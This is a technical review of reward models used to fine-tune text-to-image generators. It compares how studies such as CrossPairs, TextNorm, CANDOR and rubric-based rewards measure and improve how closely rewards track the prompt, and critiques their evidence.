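The inpainting study by Shen and colleagues shows how misleading a reward model's scores can be when used to evaluate generators. They used each of nine reward models to choose training pairs, then scored all the resulting generators with all nine models and with GPT-4, which rated aesthetics, structure and fit to the prompt. The table shows some of the results for BrushNet on one benchmark. As a control, they trained one version on pairs with randomly chosen winners.

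| Source of the training pairs | Scored by HPSv2 | Scored by PickScore | Scored by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 27.51 | 22.13 | 79.4 |
| Random choice | 27.50 | 22.13 | 79.2 |
| HPSv2 | 27.82 | 22.14 | 79.9 |
| PickScore | 27.32 | 22.25 | 82.7 |

Shen and colleagues compared twelve versions of BrushNet, including the untrained one and one that used an average of the nine models' rankings. HPSv2 scored the version trained on its own choices highest and the one trained on PickScore's choices lowest. GPT-4, however, scored the PickScore version highest.

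PickScore isn't the better reward for every generator. With the other generator, FLUX.1 Fill, GPT-4 scored the HPSv2 version highest, at 84.7, compared with 84.2 for the PickScore version, though that gap is hardly larger than the 0.4 points by which random pairs changed the score. Shen and colleagues found that HPSv2 favors bright, detailed, vivid images and that PickScore has the opposite bias. The effect of these biases therefore depends on what the generator's images look like before optimization. BrushNet's were already vibrant, so PickScore's bias corrected them, while FLUX.1 Fill's were plain and benefited from HPSv2's.

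Their test of whether a reward is reliable is too lenient. They expect a reliable reward to give high scores to generators trained on its choices, and they class CLIPScore, VQAScore and the image-and-text model Perception Encoder as unreliable because their scores sometimes fell below the starting level. But an unchanged score may only mean that the training had little effect, and a reward that is easy to exploit will pass easily, as HPSv2 did.

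Adding reward models helps only if they have different weaknesses. Ba and colleagues argue that when a generator exploits one reward, other reward models can reveal the problem, although average scores may hide it. They therefore count the share of images that beat the original generator's on every reward. With their training method, this share was 48.0% for two rewards but only 17.1% for four. This measure is stricter than an average, but it can't reveal a bias that all the rewards share. When FLUX.1-dev was trained on HPSv2, its average PickScore, ImageReward, UnifiedReward and aesthetic scores all rose while it became worse at following prompts.

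### Using a training run as a test

A short training run can reveal weaknesses in a reward that a fixed set of images would miss, because training pushes the generator toward images the reward overrates. To measure prompt dependence this way, a researcher can save the generator at regular intervals and use each saved version to generate images for the same list of prompts, not used in training. Using the same random starting noise each time makes changes between versions easier to see.

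The reward model then scores each image with its own prompt and with the other prompts on the list. Let S be the average score with the matching prompts and U the average with the others. Each image and each prompt counts equally in both averages, so the terms that depend only on the image or only on the prompt cancel in S − U. The difference therefore measures how much better the images score with their own prompts than with the other prompts.

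Suppose that S rises from 2.0 to 3.0 during training and U rises from 0.5 to 1.9. The reward has risen by 1.0, but the score with the wrong prompts has risen by 1.4, so S − U has fallen from 1.5 to 1.1. By the reward model's own scores, the images have become less specific to what people asked for. A rise in U does not by itself indicate a problem, since sharper and better-formed images may deserve higher scores with any prompt.

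None of the training results above include this measurement. It takes little compute for a CLIP-style model, and a sample of the wrong prompts would be enough for a VLM. Its main weakness is that, if the reward model can't distinguish correct from incorrect positions, it won't show that the generator has stopped placing objects correctly. Detecting that requires an outside test such as GenEval, preferably one that wasn't used to choose the reward or the training settings.

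GenEval's prompts are short and simple, so people should also judge whether images fit more realistic prompts. Asking them about one requirement at a time works better than asking which image they prefer overall. In a check of 400 such single-requirement questions from UniGenBench, five people agreed with each other 92% of the time, far more often than ImageReward's annotators did when choosing between whole images. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the majority's answer 83% of the time, so it is a useful judge for large tests. People should still check differences of 2 or 3 points between generators, particularly if one has a distinctive style that might affect Gemini's answers.

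### Reward or optimizer?

A generator that gets worse during training doesn't prove that the reward is bad. The penalty may be too weak, the updates too large or the run too long. The way the algorithm uses the scores also affects the result.

*Pref-GRPO* tested the last of these. It kept UnifiedReward as the reward model but replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of other images in the group that it outscored. The drift toward dark images became much weaker, and accuracy rose from 63.6% to 64.3% on UniGenBench and from 67.3% to 68.1% on GenEval. Part of the earlier damage therefore came from the training method. The paper's full method, which uses a different model to compare images in pairs, reached 69.5% on UniGenBench, so most of the improvement on that benchmark came with the new reward model rather than with the switch to win rates.

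Their explanation of why win rates help is only partly convincing. They argue that win rates are more spread out than raw scores, so dividing by the standard deviation no longer inflates small gaps. But in the example with the four red cups, each saturated image beats two of the three others and each plain one beats none, so the win rates are 2/3 and 0, and the normalized advantages are still +1 and −1. Win rates do limit outliers. In a group of eight images with different scores, the top image's advantage is always 1.53, while with raw scores it can approach 2.65.

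The same objection applies to their suggestion that HPSv2 fails sooner than UnifiedReward because HPSv2's scores vary less within a group. Multiplying every HPSv2 score by 100 would make the scores vary far more without changing the advantages.

To separate the two causes, experiments need to change one thing at a time. One test is to run the same reward with several penalties and optimizers and see whether the damage persists. Another is to run several rewards with one optimizer and see whether the damage depends on the reward. Comparing generators at equal KL divergence from the original is also fairer than comparing them after equal numbers of steps, because one reward may change the generator faster than another. For prompt fit, the comparison by Su and colleagues comes closest to such a controlled test. Both runs used the same starting generator, prompts and optimizer, so the gap between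 39% and 61.5% on GenEval most likely comes from the reward models. A stronger penalty might still have prevented the fall to 39%.

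## Making rewards depend more on the prompt

A developer can make a reward depend more on the prompt by changing the reward model's training, correcting its scores afterwards, or adding separate scores for whether the image meets the prompt's requirements. An early attempt added a second training task.

### Classifying the prompt

In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) generated 27,528 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The prompts asked for a specific number of objects, a color, a background or a combination of these, such as "two blue dogs in the forest". People labeled each image good or bad based on whether it matched its prompt, and a small network learned to predict these labels from CLIP's image and text vectors.

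For each image marked good, a set of rules also produced wrong prompts. An image of a red dog, for example, might get "blue dog" and "green dog". The reward then had to identify the original among N prompts:

P(c_k given x) = e^(r(x, c_k) / T) / Σ_j e^(r(x, c_j) / T)

T is a temperature, which sets how strongly a difference in score affects the probability. If c* is the original prompt and y is 1 for a good image and 0 for a bad one, the full loss is

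loss = average of (y − r(x, c))² + λ · average of [−log P(c* given x)]

The second average covers only the good images, and λ sets its weight. If the reward gave all N prompts the same score, this average would stay at log N, so lowering it below log N requires scores that change with the prompt.

Comparing prompts for a single image cancels the image-only term but not the prompt-only term. A model could still lower this part of the loss by giving higher scores to prompts that Stable Diffusion usually got right, probably those with small numbers. The squared-error part would also encourage this, because it lowers the average score of prompts whose images are usually bad.

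Lee and colleagues report that the added loss helped the reward model predict human marks for images and prompts outside its training data. This is only indirect evidence that the model depends more on the prompt, because predicting the marks doesn't involve scoring an image with a changed prompt.

### Gentler fine-tuning

A VLM is much better at matching captions to pictures than a reward model tuned from it. Su and colleagues tried three ways to keep more of that ability without new data, all using Qwen3-2B and ImageReward's preference pairs.

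Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A lower rank makes the correction simpler. With rank 8, the reward model did slightly better on the fixed-image tests than with full tuning, but was slightly worse at predicting preferences. Lowering the rank to 2 increased both differences slightly, as did tuning only the last four layers instead of nine. None of these versions came close to the untuned VLM's fixed-image accuracy.

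Weight merging averages the original and tuned models:

merged weights = (1 − λ) · original weights + λ · tuned weights

Here λ runs from 0 to 1. Pair accuracy was highest at λ = 1, which is the tuned model unchanged. Fixed-image accuracy fell below a straight line between its values at λ = 0 and λ = 1, and was especially poor when λ was small. This may be because the merged models all used the tuned model's output layer, which had been trained on features that the mostly original weights did not produce.

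Su and colleagues also tuned the probability of "Yes" directly. As described earlier, this kept most of the fixed-image accuracy but cost about 2 points of pair accuracy. The loss for this version was

−log sigmoid(P(Yes given x_w, c) − P(Yes given x_l, c))

A probability lies between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the winner can't exceed 73%. Even a perfect model would have a loss of at least 0.31 on every pair. This limit may explain some of the drop in pair accuracy. Using the log-odds of "Yes" instead of the probability would remove the limit.

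Su and colleagues treat the 2 points as a reason to look for another method, but a developer who cares mainly about prompt fit might accept that difference. Su and colleagues report no image-generation results for this version, so its value as a reward is unknown.

LoRA and merging probably failed because they limit how far the VLM's weights move without changing what the preference pairs teach.

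### Adding pairs with a shared image

Su and colleagues settled on mixing in CrossPairs, which are pairs with one image and two captions. The image-only term cancels in such pairs. The full mix has 157,209 pairs, and 119,765 of them (76%) are ordinary preference pairs from ImageReward's dataset. Of the CrossPairs, 16,376 concern spatial relations, 10,318 concern counting, and 10,750 concern which color or other attribute belongs to which object. All the pairs use the same Bradley-Terry loss and output layer.

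The table compares Qwen3-2B before tuning with two reward models trained from it, which differ only in whether the training data included CrossPairs.

| Test | Before tuning | Preference pairs only | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy, ImageReward | 55.3% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Fixed-image average | 85.4% | 78.4% | 85.3% |
| Winoground | 75.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| Swapped | 93.4% | 84.4% | 91.9% |
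| Position, WhatsUp | 91.2% | 73.2% | 92.2% |
| Relations, CV-Bench | 87.3% | 78.9% | 74.5% |
| Counting, CV-Bench | 60.4% | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| CountBench | 82.8% | 82.9% | 90.2% |

CrossPairs raised the fixed-image average by 6.9 points without lowering pair accuracy. On 500 Pick-a-Pic pairs that neither version of the model had trained on, pair accuracy was 63.2% without CrossPairs and 63.6% with them, a difference of two pairs.

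The average returned almost to its original level only because counting improved beyond its own starting point. Over the six tests that don't involve counting, the average was 90% before tuning, about 81% with preference pairs alone and about 87% with CrossPairs.

Accuracy on CV-Bench's relations test fell by another 4.4 points, even though spatial relations make up the largest group of CrossPairs. This drop could be specific to one training run. When Su and colleagues repeated the experiment with SmolVLM2, CrossPairs raised accuracy on the same test from 55.5% to 62.9%. SmolVLM2's average over all eight tests rose from 69.4% to 73.6%, reversing a little over 60% of the drop caused by preference tuning.

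Some of the training data closely resemble the tests. The images come from different datasets, but both pair an image with a correct caption and a wrong one, often made by a simple change to the correct one. A model that had learned what altered captions usually look like could score higher on the tests without getting better at matching captions to pictures. Su and colleagues acknowledge the shared structure and point to the gain on MJ-Bench, which compares two images generated from the same prompt. On MJ-Bench prompts about actions, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 68.4%, although none of the altered captions used in training changed an action. This is the best evidence that CrossPairs taught the model something more general than how to spot an altered caption.

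The pairing also seems to matter, not just the extra data. In another version, Su and colleagues used the same picture datasets but trained the VLM to answer questions about them in words, alongside the preference pairs. This version averaged 82.2% on the fixed-image tests, with 65.2% pair accuracy. A little over half of the 6.9-point gain therefore came from training on these data in any form, and the rest from turning them into pairs.

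### Better images, but a smaller lead than it looks

Using the CrossPairs reward model to choose the best of 50 images generated by SD-Turbo for each GenEval prompt gave 64.5% accuracy. The next best reward model, HPSv3, reached 62.4%. With FLUX.1-Schnell, the CrossPairs model again came first at 78.1%, followed by CLIP at 75.7%. GenEval has 553 prompts, so each lead amounts to roughly a dozen prompts.

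To estimate how much luck was involved, Su and colleagues drew 200 random subsets of the 50 images for each value of n and repeated the selection. In their figures, the lead passes two standard deviations at n = 30 with SD-Turbo and n = 40 with FLUX.1-Schnell, later than the n = 16 and n = 30 they state. At n = 16 with SD-Turbo, the lead over ImageReward is 1.5 points and the standard deviation is 1.2. At n = 50, this method can't be used to estimate luck because every subset contains the same 50 images.

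CrossPairs may also explain only part of these leads. The version trained without them was almost as good at best-of-n selection, so much of the advantage over older reward models may come from Qwen3-2B. CrossPairs mattered more in reinforcement learning. Besides the difference on GenEval, the generator trained against the version without them also scored lower on T2I-CompBench for color, position and number.

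### Comparing the score with another prompt

A developer can also correct the scores without changing the reward model, for example by subtracting each image's score with another prompt c′ to get r(x, c) − r(x, c′). The subtracted amount has to differ between images, because an amount that depends only on the prompt can't change which image wins. The image-only term cancels, as in a fixed-image test, and the offset between the two prompts is the same for every image, so only the interaction affects the order of the images. The difference between two images' corrected scores is the double difference from the crossed test.

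Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, use a correction of this kind called TextNorm. It applies the formula of the 2023 prompt classifier to a reward model that has already finished training:

TextNorm(x, c) = e^(r(x, c) / τ) / [e^(r(x, c) / τ) + Σ_j e^(r(x, c_j) / τ)]

The c_j are contrasting prompts, such as "a photo of three dogs" when the true prompt is "a photo of two dogs", and τ is a temperature. With several contrasting prompts, their offsets affect how much each one counts, so b can somewhat influence the ranking. The image-only term still cancels.

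The three invented models from the cup example show which problems this can fix and which it can't. The true prompt is "a blue cup", the only contrasting prompt is "a red cup", and τ is 1.

| Model | Red cup, original score | Blue cup, original score | Red cup, TextNorm | Blue cup, TextNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no interaction | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2, interaction too weak | 2 | 1.6 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
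| 3, correct for both prompts | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

Model 2 originally scored the red cup higher. Changing the prompt from "a red cup" to "a blue cup" lowers its score for the red cup by 1 point and raises its score for the blue cup by 0.6 points, so TextNorm picks the blue cup. Model 1 now gives a tie because its scores have no interaction between image and prompt.

### What TextNorm improved

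Kim and colleagues tested the method on 27,500 images that Stable Diffusion 2.1 made for 550 prompts. Three people judged whether each image fit its prompt, and the majority vote became its label. The measure below is the probability that an image labeled as fitting its prompt scores higher than one labeled as not fitting the same prompt. Random scoring would give 0.5.

| Reward | Chance that the good image scores higher |
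|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.764 |
| PickScore with random contrasting prompts | 0.641 |
| PickScore with contrasting prompts from a language model | 0.780 |
| The same, combined with ImageReward | 0.822 |

This is fairly direct evidence about prompt use, since the annotators' instructions put the match to the prompt first. But correcting PickScore alone added only 0.016. The larger gain came when ImageReward was added, and the comparison doesn't include the two models combined without the correction, so we can't tell how much of that gain comes from using two models. Kim and colleagues also tuned the temperature on this benchmark, which may make the full method look slightly better than it would on new prompts.

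Random contrasting prompts made PickScore worse, although they cancel the image-only term just as well. An image's score with an unrelated prompt is mostly noise for this purpose. A contrasting prompt works better if it describes a mistake the generator might make, such as three dogs instead of two. Cancelling the image-only term may also have removed some useful information, because annotators marked an image bad if its quality was poor enough to affect the match.

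In human comparisons, generators trained on TextNorm followed prompts better than those trained on ImageReward or PickScore, but with reinforcement learning their images looked worse. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because they tuned TextNorm on labels that mainly record prompt fit. A simpler explanation is that TextNorm's formula removes the image-only term, so making an image sharper or better lit doesn't raise its reward unless the change also improves its fit to the true prompt relative to the contrasting ones.

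### Measuring how much the prompt helps the generator

The same subtraction works on a score that involves no preference model. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *CANDOR*, use the image generator to judge its own images. They add known noise to a finished image, have the generator predict the noise, and measure the mean squared error (MSE). They do this with the true prompt and again with an empty one. The reward is based on

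D(x, c) = log MSE(x, empty prompt) − log MSE(x, c)

which is high when the prompt helps the generator predict the noise. Suppose the error for a detailed picture is 0.40 without the prompt and 0.36 with it. D is then log(0.40 / 0.36), or 0.105. For a plain picture on a flat background, the errors might be 0.100 and 0.098, which gives 0.020. A reward that simply favored a low error with the prompt would choose the plain picture, while D favors the detailed one.

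SOLACE, an earlier method, uses only the error with the prompt. To compare the two, Lee and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and measured correctness with GenEval's checker or software that reads the text in the image. The table shows how often each score ranked the more correct of two images higher.

| Score | GenEval | Text rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Low error with the true prompt | 48% | 51% |
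| Low error with the empty prompt | 48% | 50% |
| Difference from the empty prompt (CANDOR) | 60% | 63% |
| Difference from a mismatched prompt | 62% | 61% |
| CANDOR plus low error with the true prompt | 57% | 60% |

Among images for the same prompt, the first two scores had a correlation of 0.999, so the first score is in practice an image-only reward, even though it takes the prompt as input. It also strongly favored simple images. Its correlation with the size of the compressed image file was about −0.75, compared with about 0.1 for CANDOR.

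A mismatched prompt worked about as well as an empty one, which differs from the TextNorm result. This may be because of what the image-only term contains. For the generator's error, that term is mostly image complexity, which has almost nothing to do with correctness, so removing it helps a lot even if the reference prompt adds some noise. PickScore was already fairly good at telling correct images from incorrect ones, so such noise could hurt it more.

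Training the generator on CANDOR raised its text-rendering score from 0.63 to 0.70 and its GenEval score from 0.687 to 0.706. Adjusting classifier-free guidance, a standard setting that strengthens the prompt's influence during generation, achieved part of the GenEval gain without any training. It raised the original generator's GenEval score to 0.690, but its text-rendering score only to 0.644. In a run with the same recipe but the SOLACE reward, the GenEval score fell to 0.474 and the images became simpler, with an average file size of 213 KiB instead of 334.

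D could also rise merely because the generator got worse at predicting noise without the prompt. Lee and colleagues checked for this on a fixed set of images and found that the error with the empty prompt had fallen slightly. They tested only one base generator, so the result may not hold for others.

### Separate scores for looks and requirements

Subtraction removes the reward for good looks along with the shortcut. *Pref-GRPO* and other work described earlier suggest that a preference reward can also improve images, so a developer may want to keep it and check the prompt separately. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* combines four kinds of score:

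- A preference reward, either PickScore or a model trained on votes from the Arena website, judges the image as a whole.
- A faithfulness score is the share of yes-or-no questions about the prompt's requirements that a VLM answers "yes". There are about 18 questions per prompt. As in Davidsonian Scene Graph, questions about an object's details earn nothing if the object is missing.
- A constraint score uses similar questions to check that the image contains nothing the prompt rules out.
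- Detectors look for two faults that earlier training had produced, unrequested garbled text and photographic images for prompts that ask for another style.

Some of these scores apply only to certain prompts. A language model classified each training prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the constraint score applies only to the strict ones. A prompt for a pixel-art spaceship "with no background" is strict, while "A cat in red moccasins" is open, so the generator may add a background.

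After scaling the scores to a common range, the method adds them with equal weights:

R = P′ + F + g · K

F is faithfulness, K is the constraint score, and g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest. P′ is the preference score after a possible veto. If a detector that applies to the prompt finds a fault, the veto changes a positive preference score to 0 and leaves a negative one unchanged. For example, 1.2 would become 0, but −0.5 would stay the same. Avoiding the fault adds no bonus, so the generator can't raise its reward just by satisfying the detectors.

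The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained generator's image over the original FLUX.2-dev's, on 1,000 prompts.

| Reward | With the Arena preference model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Constraint added for all prompts | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| Constraint added for strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
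| Vetoes added as well | 63.5% | 57.1% |

Training on preference or faithfulness alone didn't work well. With faithfulness alone, the images lost detail and sometimes lacked the requested style. The switch for strict prompts helped with both preference models, although the gain with the Arena model was only 0.6 points when GPT-5.4 was used as a second judge. The vetoes didn't raise the overall win rate. Adding the detector results as an ordinary reward instead lowered it to 52.6% and 41.9%.

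These are judgments of overall quality, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from following the prompt. The win rates are also somewhat inflated, because each comes from the best of five saved versions, chosen on the same 1,000 prompts. Each configuration had only one training run.

Equal weights also allow an attractive image to beat one that follows the prompt more closely. For example, an image that scores 2 points above average on preference and 1 point below on faithfulness beats an image that is average on both. The system reduces the influence of looks but doesn't guarantee that a missing object will count for more.

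### Written criteria learned from preferences

*AutoRubric-T2I* replaces the trained preference model with a short list of written criteria. A VLM receives 256 preference pairs, explains why people chose each winner, and turns the explanations into general rules. A second VLM then scores each image against each rule, and the reward is

r(x, c) = Σ_j w_j · P(Yes given rule j, image x, prompt c)

Logistic regression fits the weights w_j so that the reward predicts the human choices. A penalty on the size of the weights removes rules that add little, and the method keeps only rules with positive weights. It then looks for pairs that the current rules get wrong and uses them to write more rules.

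With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the learned rules reached 62.5% pair accuracy on MMRB2, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3. Without the rules, the same judge scored 26.5% when ties counted as errors and 58.0% when they counted as half a point. Much of the 36-point gain over the lower score comes from breaking ties, so 4.5 points is the fairer estimate.

Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on these rewards gives better evidence about prompt fit. On the short prompts of UniGenBench++, a later version of UniGenBench, accuracy was 61.0% before training, 58.8% after training on HPSv3 and 62.7% after training on rules learned from HPSv3's preference data. Accuracy on style fell from 87.6% to 81.2% with HPSv3 and rose to 90.0% with the rules. On TIIF, another test of instruction following, both rewards raised the score, from 65.3% to 68.8% with HPSv3 and to 71.6% with the rules.

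The method doesn't favor rules about the prompt, though. The regression keeps any rule that predicts people's choices, and "the image is sharp and well lit" might predict them very well. If annotators care most about appearance, the list of rules will reflect that, but a developer can at least read the list and see this.

### Testing the judge

Writing questions from the prompt makes a reward depend on the prompt, since different prompts lead to different questions, but the answers may not depend on the image. The judge in the composed system, Qwen3.6-27B, receives the original prompt along with each question. If the prompt is "a red cup on a table" and the question is whether the cup is red, the judge could answer "yes" without checking the image. Question-based metrics have had this weakness before. In one case, a language model that didn't see the image scored almost as well as one that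 did.

Two of its developers checked the strict, neutral and open labels by labeling 400 prompts by hand. They agreed with the classifier on 77.8% of the prompts, and on 89.5% when the only question was whether a prompt is strict, which is the decision that matters. They labeled 20 of the classifier's 120 strict prompts neutral or open, so the constraint score would probably penalize some legitimate additions. The developers acknowledge that nobody audited the faithfulness questions, and they report no accuracy for the judge's answers. One VLM answers all the questions and runs the detectors, so a weakness in recognizing positions, for example, could affect several scores.

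*AutoRubric-T2I* tests its judge through pair accuracy and the quality of the trained generators. Neither measures how the scores respond when the prompt changes. Among related models, the untuned Qwen VLMs did well on the fixed-image tests, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B was only moderately better than chance on the image pairs with changed spatial relations.

Both judges would be easy to test with the methods used on ordinary reward models. For the composed system, one could keep the questions generated from a prompt and replace the image with one that breaks a known requirement of the prompt. The answer to the relevant question should change to "no", and most other answers should stay the same. A blank image would show how many "yes" answers come from the text alone.

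The reward in *AutoRubric-T2I* is a weighted sum, so its double difference is the weighted sum of the rules' double differences. Scoring two images with two prompts would show which rules respond to the prompt and how much each contributes. If one prompt asks for three cups and the other for four, a rule about the requested number of objects should account for most of the double difference, and a rule about sharpness should contribute almost nothing.
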